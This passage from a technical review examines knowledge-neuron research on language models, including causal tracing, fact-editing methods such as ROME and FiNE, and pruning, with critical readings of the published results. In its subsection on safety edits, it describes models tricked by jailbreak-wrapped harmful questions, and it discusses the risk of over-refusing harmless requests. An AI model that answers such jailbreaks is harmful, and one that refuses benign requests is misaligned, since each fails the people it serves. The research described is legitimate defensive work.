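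The exact percentages depend on the score chosen to separate the groups, and even the "consistent" facts were not very consistent. In Llama-3-8B their average score was 0.16, so about five in six of the neurons appeared for only one wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues ran a statistical test to show that the groups differed, but it proves little because they had formed the groups by splitting facts on the same score. Some of the inconsistency could also come from the search, because a neuron that scores just above the cut-off on one wording and just below it on another counts as a change even if its influence is almost the same.

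Experiments with the weights give firmer evidence. The researchers tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of either the neurons found for one wording or those found for any wording. They scored each erasure for reliability (whether it worked on the original prompt), generality (whether it carried over to rewordings) and locality (whether unrelated answers stayed the same). The best score on each measure is 1. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

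| Facts | Neurons erased | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those that score steadily across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

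For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons for one wording barely changed the model's answers to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording changed more of those answers, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

The last row shows their own "consistency-aware" method. It averages a neuron's score over all the wordings, then subtracts a penalty for variation:

$$\text{CAS} = \beta_1\mu - \beta_2\sigma$$

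Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and the two weights β set the balance between them. With both weights at 1, a neuron that scores 0.5 on each of three wordings gets a combined score of 0.5. A neuron that scores 1.5 on one wording and zero on the other two has the same average but a combined score of −0.21. For inconsistent facts, the method achieved most of the generality of erasing every wording's neurons, with far less damage.

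Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the question's wording rather than to the fact. Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion. If no neurons mattered across wordings, choosing those with steady scores could not have raised generality from 0.04 to 0.30. Some shared neurons probably exist but rank too low on any single wording to be selected for it. Reliability remained poor throughout, however, with a score of only 0.34 on the prompt that the erasure targeted, so most of the answer's support came from outside the erased neurons.

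They also reduced the attention scores at the positions that received the most attention. The activations of the question's own knowledge neurons fell sharply, and the right answer became less likely. Neurons for other wordings of the same fact changed much less, as did random neurons. The researchers take this to mean that attention selects which neurons express a fact. The result shows that the neurons depend on attention, which is expected because attention supplies much of their input. It is weaker evidence that attention only selects and MLP layers only store, because a fact could be spread over both.

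### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a successful edit proves that researchers found the right location, as many of them have assumed. The tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it already answered correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing. The procedure starts with a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In a second run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which in one example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run while restoring the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those layers carried information about the answer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability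 that comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Hase and colleagues next used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time across nine layers. Larger tracing effects generally did not predict more successful edits, although they should have if facts were easiest to change where the model stored them. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

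One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding held up when the researchers tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much of it unexplained, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

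Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to. Each layer adds to the running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others add. If so, tracing shows where information passes through the model, which may differ from where an edit can override it.

The experiment compared whole layers, not single neurons, and used short English prompts, so it doesn't directly refute Dai and colleagues. But it undermines a common argument for their view, because an edit at a knowledge neuron can succeed even if the model stores the fact somewhere else.

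Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even clearer example. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, which work in parallel within the attention layers. Earlier researchers had chosen the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each. When Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random heads, it worked much less well, so the chosen heads seemed special.

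They then used training instead of a simple formula to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Edits to random heads now worked as well as edits to the chosen ones, and nearly as well as an edit to all the heads at once. When they trained edits to single heads, five of 24 drawn at random matched the edit to all the heads, and none of the five stood out in the test that had identified the original 16.

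A random control can be misleading about location if the edit is crude. The original editing method used the same activations as the search for heads, which gave the chosen heads an advantage.

This problem is more serious for editing than for pruning. A trained edit can write new behaviour into a part of the network that the model was not using for that purpose, whereas setting a neuron to zero can only remove what it was already contributing. If zeroing four listed neurons changes an answer and zeroing random ones doesn't, the model was relying on the listed neurons for that prompt, even though the fact may not be stored in them.

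### Whether single neurons are the right unit

Researchers can also study features or circuits instead of single neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and is often easier to interpret than any one of them. A circuit is a set of connected attention and MLP components that together produce an answer. Chen, Cao and colleagues argue that neurons are "the most natural unit of study" and are easier to test and use.

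Convenience is a good practical argument for working with neurons. Anyone can zero a neuron's weights and see what happens, whereas a feature must first be extracted by another method, and removing it usually means changing the weights of many neurons slightly. But this convenience isn't evidence that each fact is stored in its own set of neurons. If a fact depends on small contributions from hundreds of neurons, deleting the top four will leave most of it intact, and deleting all of them will damage whatever else they support. How widely a fact is spread can differ between facts and between models, so it is worth checking before changing the weights.

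### Checks before changing any weights

A practitioner can run most of the necessary checks by suppressing neurons. Suppose they plan to remove the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland by pruning the neurons a search found.

1. Count answers as well as probabilities. A fall from 90% to 60% looks large, but "Dublin" is still the model's answer.

2. Keep some wordings out of the search and test on those. They should include synonyms and the reversed question, such as "Dublin is the capital of ___".

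3. Suppress the same number of random neurons from the same layers, and repeat this with at least 19 different random sets. If the choice of neurons made no difference, the listed ones would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect of all 20 sets. It also helps to try random neurons with similar activations, since silencing an inactive neuron does nothing.

4. Test related facts separately, both those with the same relation, such as other capitals, and those with the same answer, such as where to see the Book of Kells. Perplexity on ordinary text gives a rough check for wider damage.

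5. Compare the neurons found for different wordings. If few of them recur, pruning the list for one wording will probably leave the fact available through others. Neurons with steady scores across wordings are a better choice, though they may still support only part of the answer.

6. If the plan is to edit the fact instead of removing it, try the same edit at other neurons and layers, with equal effort spent on tuning each one. Should several locations work equally well, choose the one that does the least damage to other answers, even if the search ranked it lower.

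## Editing facts through neuron weights

The first edits to knowledge neurons used simple arithmetic to change about four value vectors per fact, and they failed about two-thirds of the time. Current methods succeed almost every time on the prompt they target, mainly because they use training to calculate the change. The choice of neurons affects whether an edit carries over to rewordings more than whether it works on the original prompt.

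### Replacing one answer

Dai and colleagues designed an edit that needs no training. Write *t* for the stored vector of the old answer and *t′* for that of the new one. For each of the fact's knowledge neurons, the editor replaces the value vector with

$$v_i' = v_i - t + 8t'$$

Subtracting *t* weakens the neuron's push towards the old answer, and adding eight copies of *t′* creates a strong push towards the new one. The neuron still multiplies its value vector by its activation, so the edit directly changes the score of a word *w* by

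$$\sum_i a_i\,(8\,e_w\cdot t' - e_w\cdot t)$$

where the sum covers only the edited neurons.

In the miniature model, the Dublin neuron has an activation of 1.5 and a value vector of (2, 0). To make Cork the capital, the rule changes the value vector to (2, 0) − (1, 0) + 8 × (0, 1) = (1, 8). The score of "Dublin" falls by 1.5 and that of "Cork" rises by 12, which makes "Cork" almost certain. A multiplier as large as 8 is risky for other prompts, because even where the neuron's activation is only 0.25, the edit multiplies the odds of "Cork" over "Dublin" by more than nine.

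To limit the damage, Dai and colleagues first discarded any neuron shared by at least 10% of the facts with the same relation. For a fact about a capital, this should remove neurons that help BERT name capitals in general. They then took ten facts BERT already knew from each relation, chose a random new answer of the same type for each fact, such as another city, and applied the rule.

| Result | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
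|---|---|---|
| BERT's answer changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| BERT gave the intended new answer | 34.4% | 0% |

BERT kept the old answer in just over half of the cases, and in another 14% it switched to an answer that was neither the old one nor the intended one. Still, the comparison with random neurons is convincing evidence that the choice of neurons was essential for this simple edit, because the same arithmetic on the same number of random neurons achieved nothing. Dai and colleagues expected that including more neurons would raise the success rate.

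### Erasing a type of fact

To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues used the neurons that the first procedure discarded. They found the knowledge neurons for every fact with that relation, kept the 20 that appeared most often, and set their value vectors to zero. They chose four relations that often involve personal information.

| Erased relation | Rise in perplexity on that relation | Rise on other relations | Perplexity on the erased relation, before and after |
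|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% | 1,450 → 2,996 |
| Citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% | 28 → 38 |
| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% | 2,279 → 5,202 |
| Work location | 141.2% | 10.1% | 58 → 140 |

In every row, perplexity rose far more for the erased relation than for the others, but the percentages overstate how thorough the erasure was. A perplexity of 28 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely words, so it typically gave the right country a probability of about 3.6%, which fell to 2.6% after the erasure. For places of birth, the typical probability was only 0.07% before the erasure, which suggests that BERT didn't know most of them. The averages do not show how many answers BERT had known and then lost, and the experiment had no random control.

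### Why ROME replaced the original edit

Later tests of the fact-replacement rule also went badly, including some that Niu and colleagues don't cite. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, measured success rates of 18.1% on GPT-J, 21.3% on LLaMA-2 and 17.1% on LLaMA-3. All three models scored higher before editing, between 21% and 27%. An unedited model can score above zero if the test gives credit for each matching token in a longer answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, applied ten edits in a row to LLaMA-3 and found a success rate of 14% on one dataset and zero on another.

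The design of these models may explain part of the failure. In a gated layer, a neuron can support the right answer with a negative activation and a value vector that points away from that answer. Adding eight copies of the new answer's word vector to such a neuron makes the new answer less likely. Many current models also use one set of word vectors to read text and another to score the next word, while BERT uses the same set for both. An edit that adds a vector from the wrong set may hardly affect the score. The multiplier of 8 was also chosen for BERT and may not suit a model whose vectors have a different size.

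ROME avoids these problems by calculating the change for each fact and spreading it over a whole layer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first record the activations of every neuron in a middle MLP layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Ireland". They average these over 50 random prefixes to get a typical activation pattern, *k*\*. They then use gradient descent to find an output for the layer, *y*\*, that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Ireland is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats Ireland as a country.

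The last step is a formula. If *y* is the layer's present output for the pattern *k*\*, each neuron's value vector changes to

$$v_i' = v_i + c_i\,d, \qquad c = C^{-1}k^*, \qquad d = \frac{y^* - y}{c\cdot k^*}$$

The matrix *C* records how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse shifts the change towards neurons whose activity on this subject is unusual. The edit moves every value vector in the same direction *d*, by an amount $c_i$ that differs between neurons, which makes it a rank-one matrix update. For an input with another activation pattern *k*, the edit changes the layer's output by $(c\cdot k)\,d$, so inputs whose patterns barely overlap with *c* are almost unaffected.

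The miniature model shows the difference between the two rules. Suppose *C* is the identity matrix and the edit should change the layer's output from (3.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 3.5), which swaps the scores of the two cities.

| Neuron | Original value vector | After Dai and colleagues' rule | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin neuron | (2, 0) | (1, 8) | (1.14, 0.86) |
| Cork neuron | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.57, 1.57) |
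| Neutral neuron | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.71, 1.29) |

ROME changes every neuron a little and reaches the editor's target exactly, with "Cork" at 88%. In a test of 10,000 questions on GPT-2 XL, it succeeded on 99.8% of the edited prompts and 88.1% of rewordings, while accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 24.2%. Meng and colleagues point out that this last result is weak evidence about damage, because the unrelated questions covered a very wide range of subjects and an edit is most likely to affect closely related ones.

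Pan and colleagues used ROME to change the actress Jean Smart's occupation from voice actor to cello teacher in LLaMA-2. The edited model also output the wrong birthplace for her, Hradec Kralove in the Czech Republic. ROME's design makes this kind of error likely because it ties the new output to the subject and averages over many contexts, so the layer adds nearly the same vector whether the question is about her job or her birthplace. Across the whole dataset, only 49.1% of answers about other facts on the same subject stayed the same.

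### Training a few value vectors

Pan and colleagues returned to single neurons with a method called FiNE, short for fine-grained neuron-level knowledge editing. They score each neuron by how much it directly adds to the score of the old answer:

$$\text{score}_i = a_i\,(e_t\cdot v_i)$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score token *t* of the old answer. The measure is the exponent in Geva and colleagues' formula for a neuron's effect on a word's probability. Computing it takes only one forward pass and no gradients. Like other direct measures, it misses neurons that work by activating later ones.

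The program picks the highest-scoring neurons for each token of the old answer, about 20 per fact in total, and ignores the last few layers. It then adds a vector $z_i$ to each chosen neuron's value vector and trains all these vectors together to minimise

$$L = -\log P(\text{new answer}) + \alpha L_{\text{KL}} + \beta L_{\text{repeat}}$$

The first term rewards the new answer. The second penalises changes to the model's predictions at earlier positions in the same prompt, and the third penalises repeating the new answer after the model has given it. The settings α and β weight the two penalties.

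Pan and colleagues compared FiNE with ROME on a set of false facts from Wikidata, and also ran FiNE on randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Success with another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2% | 74.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J | FiNE, random neurons | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
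| LLaMA-2 | ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-2 | FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-2 | FiNE, random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3 | ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| LLaMA-3 | FiNE | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| LLaMA-3 | FiNE, random neurons | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

With training, even randomly chosen neurons can be made to produce a new answer, which never happened with the fixed rule in BERT. Searching for neurons instead of picking them at random adds little to reliability in the two LLaMA models. It most clearly improves generality, by 11 to 30 percentage points when the test uses another name for the subject. FiNE also preserves other facts about the subject much better than ROME does, but editing random neurons preserves them almost as well, so most of this advantage must come from something other than the search. The most obvious explanation is that FiNE changes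 far fewer weights, about 97,000 in LLaMA-2 compared with about 45 million for ROME.

The locality scores also leave out the damage that FiNE is most likely to cause. FiNE selects neurons by the old answer, so these neurons tend to promote that answer whatever the subject. When Pan and colleagues changed the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, the top neurons in LLaMA-2 were ones that promote "India", "Indian" and "Indians". One of them also promotes "Indiana", and another promotes "Native". Altering these neurons could easily affect what the model says about other Indian citizens, but fewer than 1% of the locality questions in this dataset involve a different subject. The test is therefore poorly suited to detecting confusion between subjects that have the same answer, though it is well suited to detecting ROME's weakness, which is confusion between facts about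 one subject.

A successful edit also does not reliably change what follows from the fact. FiNE raised LLaMA-2's accuracy from 26.2% to 41.5% on questions that require reasoning with the new fact, but only from 26.1% to 28.8% on logically related statements. Putting the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt gave 71.2% and 70.2%, respectively. The prompt's advantage was smaller for LLaMA-3, whose answers often did not reflect the new fact, but for LLaMA-2 these results are a strong argument against editing weights when a prompt would suffice.

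### From facts to refusals

In *FiNE*, Yang, Pan and colleagues extended the method to newer models and to safety. On Qwen3-14B, the fact-editing version succeeded on 99.6% of edits and left 96.5% of other facts about the subject unchanged. ROME succeeded on 97.2% of edits and left 49.3% of the other facts unchanged.

A safety edit starts with a harmful question wrapped in a prompt that tricks the model into answering, plus an unsafe reply and a safe one, usually a refusal. The program feeds both replies to the model, finds the neurons whose activations differ most between them, and trains those neurons' value vectors to make the safe reply more likely. It then applies ordinary FiNE to the first few tokens of the safe reply, because the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

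In LLaMA-3.2-3B, FiNE raised the share of safe replies to the attacks used for editing from 17.3% to 99.5%. When the testers changed both the harmful question and the trick, the share rose from 12.2% to 99.8%. The average score on six general benchmarks fell from 47.4 to 46.3. An earlier safety-editing method called DINM achieved similar safety but cut that average to 25.6. Both methods made the model's replies more repetitive, though FiNE did so much less.

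The edit's wide spread is useful here because the goal is to refuse harmful requests in general, though it would be a serious fault in a factual edit. The spread may also make the model refuse harmless requests too often. The results do not rule this out, because the six benchmarks cover tasks such as trivia, summarising and programming, and none consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about which household chemicals to keep apart.

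### Choosing neurons for thousands of edits

Maintaining a model over time may require changing thousands of facts, and most methods that work for a single edit deteriorate when applied repeatedly. Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Prox*) designed Neuron-specific Masked Knowledge Editing (NMKE) for repeated editing. It builds on AlphaEdit, a method derived from ROME that restricts each update to directions meant to preserve existing knowledge. NMKE calculates the same kind of update but applies it only to selected neurons.

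The score adapts Yu and Ananiadou's measure by amplifying each neuron's contribution:

$$I_i = \log p(w \mid x + \lambda a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the running vector, and the amplification λ was 10 or 30 in the tests. The program scores every neuron on several prompts and keeps "knowledge-general" neurons, which have positive scores on many of the prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons, which have a very high score on at least one.

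The program decides how many neurons to keep based on the entropy of their scores, $H$, which is close to 1 if all the neurons have similar scores and close to 0 if a few dominate. It keeps a share equal to $aH + b$, with separate constants for the two kinds, so the edit changes more neurons when many seem relevant.

The result, which Liu and colleagues describe as sparse, is sparse only compared with a whole layer. In LLaMA-3-8B, NMKE selects between about 6,100 and 7,300 of the 14,336 neurons in each of five layers. That is close to half, and well over a thousand times as many as FiNE changes for one fact.

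The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B on a question-answering dataset, with one edit at a time.

| Edits so far | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | AlphaEdit | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | NMKE | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | AlphaEdit | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | NMKE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Masking does slightly worse than changing the whole layer for a handful of edits and much better for thousands, though the size of the gain depends on the model. After 2,000 edits, the gain in reliability was small on GPT-2 XL (0.90 against 0.89) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.96 against 0.92), because AlphaEdit did not collapse on either.

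Leaving some neurons completely unchanged seems to be important. When Liu and colleagues scaled each neuron's update by its score instead of using a yes-or-no mask, reliability fell from 0.96 after 1,000 edits to 0.72 after 2,000, and locality fell from 0.67 to 0.19. However, they did not compare NMKE with a mask that keeps a random half of the neurons, so its gain could come from changing fewer weights rather than from changing the right ones, as FiNE's results with random neurons would suggest.

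In another experiment, on LLaMA-2-7B, switching off the ten top-scoring knowledge-general neurons, which were active across biology and chemistry questions, cut accuracy in college biology from 37.5% to 4.2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model printed brackets and stray symbols instead of choosing an option. These neurons seem to help the model produce an answer of any kind, much like the "common neurons" for option letters and punctuation that Chen, Dejl and Toni removed from their lists. NMKE keeps such neurons in the set it edits.

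### Facts that need several steps

Edited models often answer incorrectly when a question depends on the changed fact. If an edit changes the capital of Ireland to Cork, the model should also give the Lee, not the Liffey, as the river through Ireland's capital. To do so, it has to produce "Cork" internally as an intermediate step and then use it to find the river.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, attribute the failure to neurons that standard methods overlook. In their account, the intermediate answer activates "query neurons", which in turn activate "value neurons" in later layers that make the final answer more likely. They score value neurons by how much each raises the log probability of the final answer, as Yu and Ananiadou did. They score each query neuron by the dot product of its output and a later neuron's key, since a large product means it strongly affects that neuron's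 activation.

To test the account, they switched off the top 100 query neurons in one of two middle layers of GPT-J. Performance on two-step questions fell by 46.2% for one layer and 61.9% for the other. In the next three layers they examined, the number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6, 16 to 4, and 33 to 7. This is good evidence that the earlier neurons drive the later ones, but it doesn't establish that they represent the intermediate answer.

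ACE, or Attribution-Controlled Knowledge Editing, uses the scores only to choose layers. It adds up the neuron scores in each layer, picks the layers with the highest totals for query and value neurons, and edits whole matrices there with PMET, another method based on ROME. The test set consisted of selected multi-step questions that the unedited models could already answer. MEMIT, also in the table, is a version of ROME that spreads its changes over several layers.

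| Method | Accuracy on GPT-J | Accuracy on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT | 38.6% | 18.7% |
| PMET | 37.0% | 20.8% |
| ACE | 46.5% | 58.2% |

The paper's headline gains for ACE, 9.4 and 37.5 percentage points, are over PMET. Over the best competing method for each model, the gains are 7.9 and 29.5 points. When only one fact in the chain changed, ACE scored 45.3% on GPT-J, below MEMIT's 64.3%.

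The query and value layers both contributed to ACE's accuracy. On GPT-J, leaving out the three most important query layers lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 38.8%, and leaving out the two most important value layers lowered it to 34.0%. On Qwen3-8B, the same omissions lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 45.3% and 34.7%, respectively.

ACE's results are a good reason to edit more than one part of a chain, but they do not establish that neuron scores are the best way to find those parts. ACE also uses multi-step prompts while editing, which could account for some of its lead. The tests removed chosen layers without trying the same number of other layers in their place. The paper also places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers.

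### Facts reached through text or images

Some models accept pictures as well as text, and an edit that works with one kind of input can fail with the other. For example, after a fact about a person is corrected using a photograph and a question, the model may still give the old answer when the question contains only the person's name. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, looked for the cause in three such models.

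They scored neurons in much the same way as FiNE, first with a text-only question that named the subject, then with a picture and a question that referred only to "the person in the image". The two lists of 50 top neurons had an overlap score of only 0.018 in InstructBLIP but about 0.3 in Qwen-VL, so the separation is less sharp in some models.

DECODE trains a separate set of added vectors for each list. It edits the two lists in turn, using the matching kind of input for each. The table compares it with FiNE and ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by gradient descent without first selecting neurons. Locality here measures how similar the model's answers to unrelated text questions are before and after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100.

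| Model | Method | Success, text only | Success, picture and text | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 98.2% | 99.4% | 32.1 |
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3% | 86.5% | 40.1 |
| InstructBLIP | DECODE | 96.3% | 91.7% | 46.1 |
| LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 99.7% | 100.0% | 21.1 |
| LLaVA | FiNE | 92.7% | 97.0% | 28.0 |
| LLaVA | DECODE | 94.5% | 91.1% | 54.3 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.2% | 98.8% | 0.7 |
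| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 79.8% | 92.3% | 18.8 |
| Qwen-VL | DECODE | 92.7% | 97.6% | 68.5 |

DECODE removes most of the gap between the two kinds of input. It also changes the model's other behavior less than fine-tuning does, although fine-tuning has the highest success rates in almost every column. A locality score of around 50 is still poor for anyone who needs the rest of the model to stay the same.

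Fu and colleagues conclude that the models keep separate pathways for facts reached through text and through images, but their results after each stage of editing fit this conclusion poorly. In InstructBLIP, editing only the image neurons made 86.7% of the text-only answers correct, slightly more than the 84.0% for pictures with text. In LLaVA, editing the text neurons fixed only 65.9% of the text-only answers, and then editing the image neurons raised this to 94.5%. The top-scoring neurons for text and for images can overlap little even if each kind of input also depends on many neurons that rank lower for the other. Editing both sets is a sensible precaution whether or not the pathways are separate.

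### How many neurons, which layers, and what kind of change

Editing more neurons usually improves generality but harms locality. When Pan and colleagues raised the number of edited neurons in LLaMA-2 from one to 20 per answer token, the edit carried over better to other names for the subject and to related questions, but other facts about the subject were preserved slightly less well. Fu and colleagues saw the same trade-off. Editing the text and image neurons as one combined set worked better than editing only the neurons for pictures with text, but it damaged more unrelated answers.

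The choice of layer can matter as much as the number of neurons. The table shows results for FiNE on LLaMA-2. The fluency score measures the variety of short word sequences in the model's output, so a low score means repetitive text. The unedited model's fluency score was 583.

| Neurons from | Edit success | Success with another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged | Fluency |
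|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 only | 99.0% | 73.7% | 80.2% | 571 |
| Layer 15 only | 100.0% | 86.9% | 90.7% | 550 |
| Layer 25 only | 100.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% | 556 |
| Any layer except the last few | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% | 542 |
| Any layer | 99.3% | 89.9% | 75.5% | 408 |

Reliability is almost the same in every row, so testing only the edited prompt would give no reason to prefer one layer over another. The last few layers are clearly a bad place to edit. They affect word choice almost directly, and including them made the text much more repetitive without improving generality.

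ROME also edits this model at layer 5. The two methods had similar reliability there, and both succeeded on 72% to 74% of prompts that used another name for the subject. But FiNE left 80.2% of other facts about the subject unchanged, against 49.1% for ROME. The methods also calculate their changes differently, so the number of neurons may not explain the whole gap.

Adding a fixed vector, as Dai and colleagues did, takes almost no computation once the neurons are known, and the editor can see exactly what changed. But one strength has to suit every neuron and every fact. Training finds a suitable strength and direction for each neuron, so it can succeed even at badly chosen neurons. It requires gradients and several rounds of adjustment, but it need not be slow when few neurons change. At full numerical precision, FiNE took between a sixth and a quarter of the time that ROME and MEMIT took.

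Training can also reach its target in unwanted ways. Without the penalty on repetition, a model edited to name Los Angeles as the next Olympic host was more likely to continue with "Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles". When Pan and colleagues allowed edits in every layer, removing this penalty lowered fluency from 408 to 351. The penalty on other changes to the model's predictions had surprisingly little effect. With the last layers excluded, removing it lowered the share of unchanged facts about the subject only from 92.6% to 92.3%. This second penalty covers only earlier words in the edited prompt, so it doesn't directly train the model to preserve its answers to other questions. To protect particular facts, such as the citizenship of other people from the same country, an editor could add prompts about them to the training objective and keep further examples aside for testing.

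## Pruning influential neurons to raise accuracy

Editing a model requires deciding in advance what it should answer, while pruning can aim for more right answers across a whole task without anyone specifying them. Ali and colleagues deleted the neurons that contribute most to a model's answers, and accuracy rose for every model and English-language task they tried. Most of the gains are too large to be due to chance, but it is much less clear that they come from removing bad reasoning.

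### Ten questions and one layer

The method starts with ten questions drawn at random from a benchmark's training portion. For each question *q*, Ali and colleagues take the logit of the model's top answer, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Call this logit $M_q$. They use integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to it, scaling the neuron's gate weights $g_i$ up from zero, and average the results:

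$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{q=1}^{10}\int_0^1 g_i\cdot\frac{\partial M_q(\alpha g_i)}{\partial g_i}\,d\alpha$$

They then test deletions by zeroing the gate weights of the top-scoring 5%, 10%, and so on up to 40% of neurons, in one layer at a time. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are 32 × 8 = 256 settings. They keep the setting with which the model answers the most of the ten questions correctly.

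Each layer of this model has 14,336 neurons, so the smallest deletion removes about 717 and the largest about 5,734. Both are far more than the four or so neurons per fact that Dai and colleagues found in BERT, but even the largest is only 1.25% of the model's neurons.

Only the scoring step of Ali and colleagues' method works without labels, though they present the method as needing none. The scoring uses $M_q$, the logit of the model's top answer, whether or not that answer is right. Choosing the layer and share requires counting correct answers, so it takes ten labelled examples, compared with 40 and 150 for two rival methods they cite.

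### Why deleting influential neurons could help

One would expect a model's most influential neurons to be useful. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026) found that deleting about 10% of neurons, the most task-specific ones, made performance collapse in models specialised for mathematics and programming. The score above also doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. If a model gets eight of the ten questions right, most of the contributions the score adds up are to right answers.

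Ali and colleagues answer that the role of high-scoring neurons differs by layer. In some layers, these neurons may carry a shortcut that overrides better-founded signals from the rest of the network, as the Dublin neuron did in the miniature model when the question was about Ireland's second-largest city. In other layers, they are necessary, and deleting them lowers accuracy. The search over layers is supposed to distinguish the two cases.

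The evidence that the deleted neurons encoded shortcuts is indirect. Ali and colleagues infer it from the rise in accuracy after deletion, and they don't identify any keyword or pattern that those neurons responded to.

### The gains

The tasks are inference between sentences (NLI), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), film-review sentiment with two classes (SST-2) or five (SST-5), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and a choice between two possible causes or effects (Balanced COPA). The table shows percent accuracy before and after pruning.

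| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 63.11 → 63.78 | 59.34 → 61.03 | 66.68 → 69.64 | 65.66 → 70.45 |
| MMLU | 44.90 → 49.68 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 70.17 → 74.59 |
| SST-2 | 88.63 → 93.54 | 88.87 → 92.14 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 87.61 → 90.36 |
| SST-5 | not tested | 48.83 → 50.70 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 42.53 → 52.85 |
| BoolQ | 70.52 → 78.12 | 75.19 → 82.35 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 82.04 → 84.43 |
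| Balanced COPA | 70.80 → 74.40 | 88.80 → 95.20 | 93.20 → 95.40 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

A few of these gains are negligible. For example, Qwen answers just three more of Balanced COPA's 500 test questions correctly. Other gains are large, such as Qwen's 10 points on SST-5.

On Llama 2, pruning beat the best of several methods that steer a model's internal vectors by less than two points on MMLU, SST-2 and BoolQ, and lost narrowly on NLI. Fine-tuning on the full training data did far better, reaching 90.07% on NLI, 96.70% on SST-2 and 88.75% on BoolQ. Pruning closed about 60% of the gap to fine-tuning on SST-2, 40% on BoolQ and almost none on NLI.

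Someone with ten labelled examples could more simply put them in the prompt. Ali and colleagues did not compare pruning with prompting, so their results don't show that pruning is the best use of the examples.

They also pruned Llama 2 for a version of COPA in eight other languages, again testing each pruned model on the language it was pruned for. Accuracy rose by about six points in Italian and Chinese and stayed the same in Thai. In Swahili, Tamil and Turkish it remained close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two options.

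### How much ten examples can show

Suppose all 256 pruning settings left a model's accuracy at 80%. With each setting, the model would have a $0.8^{10} = 0.107$ probability of answering all ten questions correctly, so about 27 settings would look perfect by luck. Because the settings overlap, this number would vary widely from one set of ten questions to the next, but it would still average about 27. With a setting that really raised accuracy to 90%, the model would get all ten right only 35% of the time, so the search has little power to distinguish a good setting from an ordinary one.

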